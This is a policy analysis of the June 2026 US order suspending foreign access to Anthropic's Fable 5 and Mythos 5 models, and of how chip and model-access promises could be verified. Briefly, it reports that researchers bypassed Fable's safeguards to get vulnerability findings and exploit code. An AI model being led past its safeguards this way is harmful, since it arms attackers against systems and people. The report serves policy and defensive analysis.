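G42 and Malaysia's data centers have to believe that Washington will keep supplying them if they keep their promises. In June 2026 foreign users lost access to two American AI models, though they had broken no promise. The Commerce Department had ordered the developer, Anthropic, to get a license before giving any foreign person access, and Anthropic could comply only by turning the models off for everyone. The more widely used one returned on July 1. The same department licenses chip exports, so clients that depend on American chips had reason to pay attention to the order, even though it did not concern chips.

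### The three letters

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that used it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that organizations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos this way, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

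The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

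Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Such letters usually concern specific foreign parties, such as those linked to weapons programs, and Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but Anthropic said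 the letter gave no details. The military intelligence rule covers only certain countries, but the order applied equally to users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Norway.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Commerce had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, much as it had allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in Johor. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on many of those answers, a practice called distillation. But the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. An Anthropic customer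 with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others with the report could repeat the test. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible reason for the order, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but this account has a single source.

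On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would end the order. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) set a deadline of June 26. That day, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos without a license. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that an annex listed the partners and that Lutnick could change the list "at any time." Lutnick cited progress in the talks but did not explain what standard Anthropic had met.

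The approved partners were American organizations. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, a blog post that cites Semafor, gives their number as about 100 companies. Foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic could use Mythos, but a power company in an allied country could not.

A third letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more programming requests that are harmless. Anthropic was still working with the government on June 30 to restore Mythos to its foreign partners, although it no longer needed a license.

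### How a hosted model differs from a shipment of chips

Fable and Mythos are hosted models, which run in data centers that their developer or its cloud providers control. If Washington stops chip sales to a client, the client keeps the chips it has already installed, which lose value over several years. A client that loses access to a hosted model has nothing left to run, so its benefit after a cut-off, w in the compliance condition, depends entirely on other suppliers.

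In June those alternatives were quite good, since Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still worked. But most of them were American too. On June 26, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners it had named to the government. A client that spreads its work across three American developers is protected if one of them fails, but the US government could still cut off its access to all three.

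Hosting also means a client has to make fewer promises. The client never holds the weights, so it cannot copy them or leave them on a badly guarded server. The developer can see the requests, which makes misuse easier to detect. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Distillation remains a risk, since a client could save the model's answers and train another model on them.

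A patron can restore a hosted model as quickly as it withdrew it, which makes the penalty easier to use but also lighter. In the earlier example, compliance was worth 90 a year and cheating brought an immediate advantage of 25. Even a client with no alternative would lose only about 4 from an 18-day suspension. To deter cheating, the suspension would have to last more than three months, even if detection were certain. Real interruptions can do more harm than this suggests, since Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task. Still, a suspension short enough to be painless for the patron will rarely deter a client with much to gain.

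Americans also lost access to the models under the June order. Companies that used them through the large cloud platforms lost access too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and applied wherever its models ran. The second letter was more precise because it listed organizations, whose identity is easier to check than a user's nationality.

Two months before the order, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that chips are not a permanent chokepoint and that governments should also control access to running models. The two controls affect different clients. Switching off Fable would hurt a British company that depends on it but do little to an Emirati agency running an open-weight model on its own chips.

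### What allies said, and what they paid for

Three days after the order, the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron had warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But at the summit he looked for a way to get access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Over dinner, several delegations talked with Lutnick about an access scheme for "trusted partners," which could be countries or companies. The European Union avoided a public quarrel and asked for closer cooperation, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). In a joint statement, the leaders promised better coordination on AI, but the access scheme was still under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

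Politicians were blunter at home. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Macron called for a joint French and Indian effort, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

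The money tells a different story. Nolan and Woodward and Rogoyski describe these programs:

| Program | When it began | What it amounted to in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU technological sovereignty package | June 3, 2026 | A target of €422 billion over ten years, with financing unconfirmed |
| EU InvestAI | Before the order | A plan to raise €200 billion and build four or five very large data centers, with imported chips |
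| British public compute | Before the order | £2 billion committed; capacity had already grown about tenfold in a year |
| British Sovereign AI Unit | Investment phase from April 2026 | £500 million to invest in domestic companies |
| British national supercomputer | Hardware plan of June 2026 | £750 million planned, for completion in 2030 |

Governments had already decided on most of this before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. It may have made the programs easier to defend, but the clearest new responses were speeches and talks. Existing capacity is small. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. A national data center full of American chips protects a country against losing a hosted model but leaves it dependent on Washington for the next generation of chips.

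Open-weight models are a much cheaper hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running one for a government's most sensitive work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects countries that fear another withdrawal to turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, says customers in Europe and Asia are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Both claims are plausible, but large contracts with other suppliers or falling American sales would be better evidence.

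Relying on Chinese open-weight models as a hedge has its own political risks. In July, reports that Washington might restrict them led a group representing 179 founders and companies to object. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a separate statement in favor of open weights. China could also withhold its future models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights domestically, along with enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips.

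### Do sudden withdrawals strengthen threats?

The June order removed much of the doubt that Washington would cut off its allies. Clients could reasonably doubt this before, because American companies would lose revenue and the administration was promoting American AI around the world. But officials accepted the shutdown of a model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use, just before the president met the leaders of several affected countries. Clients should now take a similar threat about chips more seriously. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that such unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but could also encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

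The counterargument is that a client has little reason to comply if compliance doesn't protect its access, as in the model of a patron that changes its terms. Foreign governments could not have avoided the June order, because it set no conditions for them to meet, and as far as anyone knows, nothing they did ended it. Lutnick's first exceptions went to American organizations. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order also undercut the administration's own policy of exporting American AI. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told American security agencies to use several AI suppliers and keep control of their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then did to its allies what the memorandum said no vendor should be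 able to do to the United States.

The threat worked best on Anthropic, which, unlike the foreign users, had something to offer in return. Within 18 days the company had trained a new classifier and promised the government early access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for tests. Some of these promises extended existing cooperation. Still, they are promises about evaluation, which the US government never publicly asked G42 to make.

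There is less evidence about how foreign governments responded. They asked for access instead of retaliating, and Britain, Japan and others still signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, so the order did not drive them out of the American coalition. But the declaration required little of them, and no government appears to have accepted an inspection or dropped a Chinese supplier because of the order. There is also no visible large new spending on alternatives. Building alternatives is slow, however, as it was with India's own supercomputers, so a few months of evidence cannot show that allies have stopped worrying.

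Over a longer period, other countries could try to build their own alternatives, as they did in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China invested in theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate, because the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year and a country would have to keep spending to keep up. Allies will therefore probably settle for partial substitutes, which would weaken American leverage without ending it.

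The counterargument seems stronger where a promise must last. The order gave clients good evidence that Washington is willing to cut them off but almost none that good behavior would prevent it. A single interruption of less than three weeks might not matter much if it were clearly an emergency measure, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's whole approach volatile. Chip policy gives clients little reassurance either, since Washington lifted the license requirement for G42 nine days after Fable returned and in November imposed one on Malaysia and four other countries.

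### Guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent states negotiate standing guarantees, like the ones governments use for energy and defense supplies. They want published criteria for restricting access, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks the agreement.

Published criteria would probably do the most good with the fewest drawbacks. They would make the threat of withdrawal clearer without weakening it. If Washington said which model abilities or kinds of misuse would lead to a withdrawal, a client could tell an emergency from a punishment and would know how to avoid punishment.

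Consultation is harder, because a dangerous jailbreak might leave only hours to act. Any agreement would need an exception for emergencies, and American officials would decide when to use it. In June, though, a few days of talks would have added little risk if Anthropic is right that other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown.

The letter of June 26 shows that exemptions are practical. Lutnick could have put allied cybersecurity agencies and power companies on the same list as the American organizations. Each addition would have created another place where someone could misuse the model, but Anthropic had already chosen foreign partners for Mythos and could monitor what they did.

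The remedies are the weakest part of the proposal. A commerce secretary's guarantee does not bind a successor, and the same secretary could withdraw it a month later. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for legislation because officials can undo executive measures as easily as they make them. A law would help, but Congress usually lets presidents waive such rules for national security, as it did for Pakistan. Woodward and Rogoyski concede, when discussing satellites, that assurances are never fully credible, which implies that even a good agreement would only slow the search for alternatives.

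They say less about what the dependent states would promise in return. A guarantee of access in every circumstance would protect a state that broke its promises as well as one that kept them, and Washington would lose its leverage. If the guarantee let Washington end access only for listed violations or in a defined emergency, Washington could still punish a breach, and a dependent state would know that keeping its promises protected its supply.

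Some allies could back such an agreement with leverage of their own, though most clients have nothing comparable. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the lithography machines that advanced chip factories need, so the Netherlands could withhold them if the United States broke the agreement.

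## How each promise can be checked

A guarantee that lets the United States end access only for listed violations is useful only if someone can establish that a violation took place. American officials can often establish that chips have left the country they were approved for, but they may never learn that someone has copied a model's weights. Evaluations are a separate problem, because no client appears to have promised any in return for chips.

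### Security levels for model weights

Discussions of how well a developer guards its weights often use five security levels from the American research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the minimum protection that would probably stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of what it adds |
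|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on employees' own machines |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
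| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | Buildings and hardware that take years to plan |

RAND does not count insiders among the attackers at SL2. A data center at that level might keep out most hackers but be unable to stop its own administrator from copying the weights to a ministry's servers. Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no AI company yet met SL3.

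Even the higher levels assume that the organization running the model wants to protect it. A host government that wanted an American model could send its own engineers into the building and order the staff to cooperate.

RAND offered the levels as guidance and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a chip license required only "SL3", the two governments could disagree about what counts as meeting it. Later work has mostly extended the levels. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data center operators and chip providers, that is writing a standard for SL5. The first version of the standard focuses on buildings and equipment, because developers have to start on those now to have a chance of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

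*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds five parallel levels for the methods developers use to build models and identifies 44 ways of stealing knowledge of those methods. An engineer can pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation, or a visitor can read it off a screen, so a client could learn a valuable training method without leaving a record in any log.

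### Audits, break-in tests and silent theft

An auditor checks whether the promised protections exist, for example by confirming who holds the encryption keys and how many people can access the weights. A penetration test goes further by having hired attackers try to break in. RAND's security levels call for outside reviews at SL2. SL3 adds continuous penetration testing and an elite outside team that can study the system's design and code, and at SL4 the testers try to extract the weights.

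Hired attackers can prove that the data center has a weakness by getting in, but a failed attempt shows only that one team could not do so at that time with its budget. A foreign intelligence service may have more time, or may be paying someone who works at the data center. The result also goes out of date, since any software update can introduce a new weakness. A patron should therefore insist on choosing the testers and on repeating the test at short notice.

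The theft of a model may leave no trace, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas smuggling a chip leaves an empty slot in a server. The best chance of noticing the theft is while the data is leaving, because frontier models take up terabytes. A two-terabyte file would take about half an hour to copy over a connection carrying one gigabyte a second, but 23 days if hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second. RAND recommends such limits at SL4, along with hardware protection for the logs, since an intruder who controls the system could otherwise erase the evidence.

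RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Both became known because copies circulated publicly. A government that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to publish it.

Outsiders can check a client's precautions several times a year but can't confirm that nobody has stolen the weights. The old supercomputer safeguard plans dealt with a similar problem by making a missing log a violation in itself, and a chip agreement could do the same.

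### Counting chips

End use is easier to check because chips are physical objects with serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that officials or companies could introduce within about a year. It rates how reliably each method would detect a violation, but these ratings are judgments, not test results.

| Method | How often | What it can show | How a cheat might defeat it | Rating |
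|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Each sale | The declared buyer and route | Forgery | Low |
| Site visit | Occasionally | Whether chips are present and working | Dummy servers | High |
| Live video | More often than visits | Much the same, without the travel | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Return of a randomly chosen chip | At short notice | Whether the chip is nearby | A false serial number | High |
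| Response times | Almost continuously | Roughly where a running chip is | Tampering with the network or servers | High |
| Customer checks | Before a sale | Who owns the customer | A front company | Medium |
| Usage logs | Twice a year | How much computing each customer got | Splitting work among providers | Medium |

On a site visit, inspectors can compare a random sample of serial numbers with export records instead of checking every chip. If an operator has secretly sold a tenth of its 10,000 chips, the chance that 30 randomly chosen chips are all still there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the operator sold only 100 chips, inspectors checking 30 serial numbers would miss the sale 74% of the time. They would need to check about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%.

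These figures assume that inspectors visit the data center. If they visit one data center in ten each year, the operator that sold a tenth of its chips has about a 10% chance of getting caught that year. In the repeated game, the patient client with good alternatives complies only if the chance of detection and punishment is at least 28%, so a 10% chance of detection would not deter it even if punishment were certain. Visiting more sites would help more than checking more chips at each one.

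Inspectors also have to recognize fake equipment and impostors. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want companies to name their representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check credentials against the list on arrival. Inspectors should also make sure the equipment runs. They can also verify a chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

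A cheaper alternative is to ask an operator to send a particular chip to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which is too little time to retrieve it quietly from a buyer in China. The disruption would be small, because data centers already replace chips that fail. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. Inspectors should follow up on reported failures, since an operator could report a working chip as broken and sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues say one of the hard problems of compute security is verifying that obsolete chips are really out of use.

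Visits to declared sites can miss undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s and failed to discover its secret weapons program. It later began to assess everything it knew about a country together instead of checking each facility separately. For chips, the equivalent would be comparing a country's chip imports with the number of chips in its known data centers.

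American monitoring of exported weapons shows how quickly inspections can fall behind. The Defense Department requires regular serial-number inventories of especially sensitive weapons it has sent abroad. In January 2024 its inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of such weapons sent to Ukraine. The department had too few monitoring staff there, and the war limited where they could go. An overdue inventory doesn't mean that a weapon is missing, and the review did not examine whether any had been diverted. Staff shortages or fighting in the Gulf could delay chip inspections in the same way.

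Avellar and Grunewald say the Bureau of Industry and Security has a fairly small budget and outdated technology. They think the $450 million the administration requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would still be too little. They suggest accrediting private auditors, though no system for doing so exists yet. Such a system could provide many more inspectors, but an auditor that depends on a data center for its fees would have a reason to be lenient.

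### Locating a chip by its response time

A server in a known place can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, because the answer requires its secret key, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, which reduces the limit to roughly 1,000 kilometers. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to compute its answer.

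Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through fiber. An answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion can also cause a delay. Inspectors would have to repeat the test and investigate chips whose answers are always slow.

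*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how to combine the distances from several servers into an estimate of the chip's position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the result relatively imprecise. The imprecision hardly matters in Johor, but it does near China's border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip that answers a server there in 10 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or China.

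A cheat can hide a chip's exact position by delaying its responses, but speeding them up is harder. If inspectors base their estimates on typical internet speeds, a chip on a fast private fiber line will look closer than it is. But no signal can travel faster than light, so the 1,500-kilometer limit holds unless the cheat takes over the server or extracts the chip's key.

The method also works only on chips that are running and connected. A chip stored in a warehouse or kept offline by a smuggler can't respond, so an agreement would have to specify how long a chip may go without responding before someone goes to look for it.

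Engineers have built a basic location tool for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which are trivial amounts for Nvidia. The company is developing its own location tool, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. But the tool is optional, and an operator that plans to sell its chips to a smuggler won't turn it on. To work for enforcement, using the tool would have to be a condition of the sale.

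### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of checking. It was introduced in May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the bill would be part of a package of changes to the Senate's annual defense bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip measures for the first time. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

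The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment, but his account is plausible given the working prototype and Nvidia's own tool.

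The March version of the Chip Security Act is weaker than its supporters suggest when they talk about location tracking. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including measuring response times, inspecting sites and accepting statements from the companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator might know when to expect them. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the visits to Israel's Dimona reactor showed how much a host can hide when it knows the date of an inspection.

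The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, it might not require any way to locate the chips G42 imports before its approval ends in April 2027. Tracking also wouldn't help with rented chips, like those a Johor data center reportedly ran for Alibaba.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

To find forbidden customers, an exporter or data center collects company records, looks for hidden owners and compares the names with American blacklists. Commercial software can search large numbers of corporate filings, but it will miss an owner that doesn't appear in them. A Chinese developer could also buy an established company with a believable need for chips. The check covers ownership only on the day of the sale, so the data center has to repeat it as ownership changes.

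Usage logs show how much computing each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers calculate this by multiplying a chip's top speed by the share of that speed the customer used, the running time in seconds and the number of chips, and report it twice a year. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a customer that runs 1,000 of them for 90 days at 40% of top speed performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reaching 10²⁶, the level at which the abandoned diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take about 32,000 chips over the same period.

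If a provider keeps honest logs, a customer that uses 32,000 chips for three months will stand out, but one that needs much less can be hard to tell apart from ordinary users. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the worst uses, such as weapons development, may not require exceptional amounts of computing. A customer can also split its work among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Providers would have to share information to notice this, as banks do to detect fraud.

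The November 2026 rule is simpler to check because its threshold is based on how much computing capacity a Chinese company can use, not what the company uses it for. An auditor needs only the customer's identity and a record of the chips assigned to it, neither of which reveals what the customer computed.

### No chip agreement requires evaluations

No agreement to supply AI chips is publicly known to require the buyer to let anyone evaluate an AI model, though the unpublished conditions for G42 and Humain could include such a requirement. The clearest recent promise of early access for testers came from an American company, Anthropic, after the government made it withdraw two models.

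The January 2026 rule on chips for China requires independent testing of the chips but has no provision for assessing what models trained on them can do. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter said. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. The rule also bars cloud providers from passing on weights trained on these chips to users the license application didn't name, unless the bureau agrees.

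American officials have already written rules for choosing an independent tester. They could use similar rules to choose testers for models, though testing a model takes different skills and much more cooperation from its owner.

Government institutes like the ones that tested Kimi K3 are the obvious candidates to do the testing. Belfield describes how their involvement could grow. A developer would first notify its government before a large training run and later submit a risk assessment. Outside testers would examine the finished model, and regulators might eventually decide whether it could be released. Testing before release matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

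The testers' access determines what they can find. With an ordinary account, they test the model with its safeguards on, which may hide dangerous abilities. With the safeguards off, they can measure the model's full abilities. If they also have the weights, they can train it further, as a determined attacker would. A good result is never conclusive, since a better team might have found more.

A client that only hosts an American model has much less to prove. The developer can have the model tested in the United States, and the client then has to show that it runs the same version. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the file of weights, for the client's copy and compare it with that of the tested model. If the client trains the model further, the fingerprint changes and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

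A client that trains its own model may be the only party that knows what the model can do, or even that it exists. Usage logs could reveal a large training run, and testers could then ask for the model. But the client could hand over a weaker version, or delay handing it over until after release. The client might also fear that American testers would pass its methods to American companies.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons skills involve sensitive national security information that could leak to a rival. They think rivals could cooperate more safely on verification methods and shared protocols. The risk is smaller between partners, but an American institute might still refuse to show its test questions about weapons to a client's engineers.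 The client would then have to accept results it couldn't fully check.

### Testing without the developer's consent

The British and American institutes didn't need permission to test Kimi K3, because Moonshot had published its weights. They could run it on their own computers, where Moonshot couldn't watch or interfere, and this access was enough to measure its hacking ability.

A patron could test any client's open-weight model in the same way, whatever the client had promised. These tests would be a useful backup and could help defenders prepare, but they would come after the release, too late to keep the model from spreading. The weights also don't show whether the developer has a stronger, unpublished model.

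Without the developer's consent, testers can examine a closed model only by using it as customers. They might find serious problems this way, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable, but the developer can close their accounts. If a client's security agency keeps a model entirely to itself, outsiders can't test it.

### Tying chips to shared standards

Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement would make access to advanced chips depend on evaluations. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export certain nuclear materials and equipment to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. A new international AI agency would set standards for national rules on frontier AI, including safety tests, and check that governments apply them. The countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that met the standards. A country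 that fell short could regain access by correcting the problem.

Belfield would build this up in four phases:

1. Each chip gets an identity number, and sellers report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Every owner is responsible for its chips until it records a transfer, and auditors check the registry at random.
3. New chips include security features, such as location checks or a requirement for regular electronic permission to keep running.
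4. Countries outside the system can no longer buy large quantities.

The third phase could solve the problem of installed stock. If chips stop working without regular permission, a client that breaks its promises loses the use of the chips it already has as well as future deliveries. In the repeated game, this reduces what the client still earns after a cut-off, so a smaller chance of punishment is enough to deter it. But after June 2026 many governments would hesitate to buy chips that Washington could switch off. They would probably want the agency, or several countries together, to control the permissions.

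Published standards would give clients the predictability that American policy has lacked, and an international agency would have less reason than the Commerce Department to excuse a country because of its investments. But the agency wouldn't own any chips. It could declare that a country had broken the rules, but Washington would still have to stop the sales, and it failed to stop aid to Pakistan in a similar situation. By contrast, the July 2026 rule for the UAE rewarded a partner without requiring evaluations.

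Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production. He also thinks that importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it, as some countries resent the unequal terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that China might see it as hostile. The proposal depends on his assumption that frontier models will keep needing huge numbers of chips in a few places. Even if he is right, the agency could take a long time to become useful. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but didn't agree on its model for inspections under the treaty until the early 1970s.

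In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system that could halt training runs above a certain amount of computing, using chip registries, customer checks and limits built into the hardware. They argue that evaluations can't rule out dangers nobody has thought to test for. A limit on computing is also easier to check than a model's behavior, but it needs frequent revision as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. They admit that some of the hardware isn't ready. A client that wants to train frontier models would also find such a limit much harder to accept than a test.

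### Which breaches would come to light

End use covers breaches that differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, so a ranking has to separate them:

| Rank | Breach | How outsiders might find out | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving many chips abroad | Response times, visits, requests to return chips | Small numbers and chips not yet installed |
| 2 | Skipping a promised evaluation | The model's public release | Models for internal use |
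| 3 | Serving a forbidden customer | Ownership checks and usage logs | Front companies and divided orders |
| 4 | Letting an approved customer do forbidden work | Unusual amounts of computing, informants | Most small projects |
| 5 | Copying model weights | Unusual outgoing data, or the model turning up elsewhere | Probably most careful thefts |

Moving chips abroad ranks first on the assumption that location checks are mandatory. With today's optional tools and occasional visits, it would probably rank below skipping an evaluation, since anyone can see that a developer has released a model without one.

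Informants may be more useful than instruments for detecting the breaches at the bottom. Washington learned of Taiwan's plutonium facility from one of the program's own officials, and Singapore's police began their server investigation after an anonymous tip. Senator Mark Warner's office announced in May 2026 that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). An engineer who reported a colleague for copying an American model's weights might not qualify for that reward, because the bill concerns illegal exports and the November rule removed the export classification for model weights.
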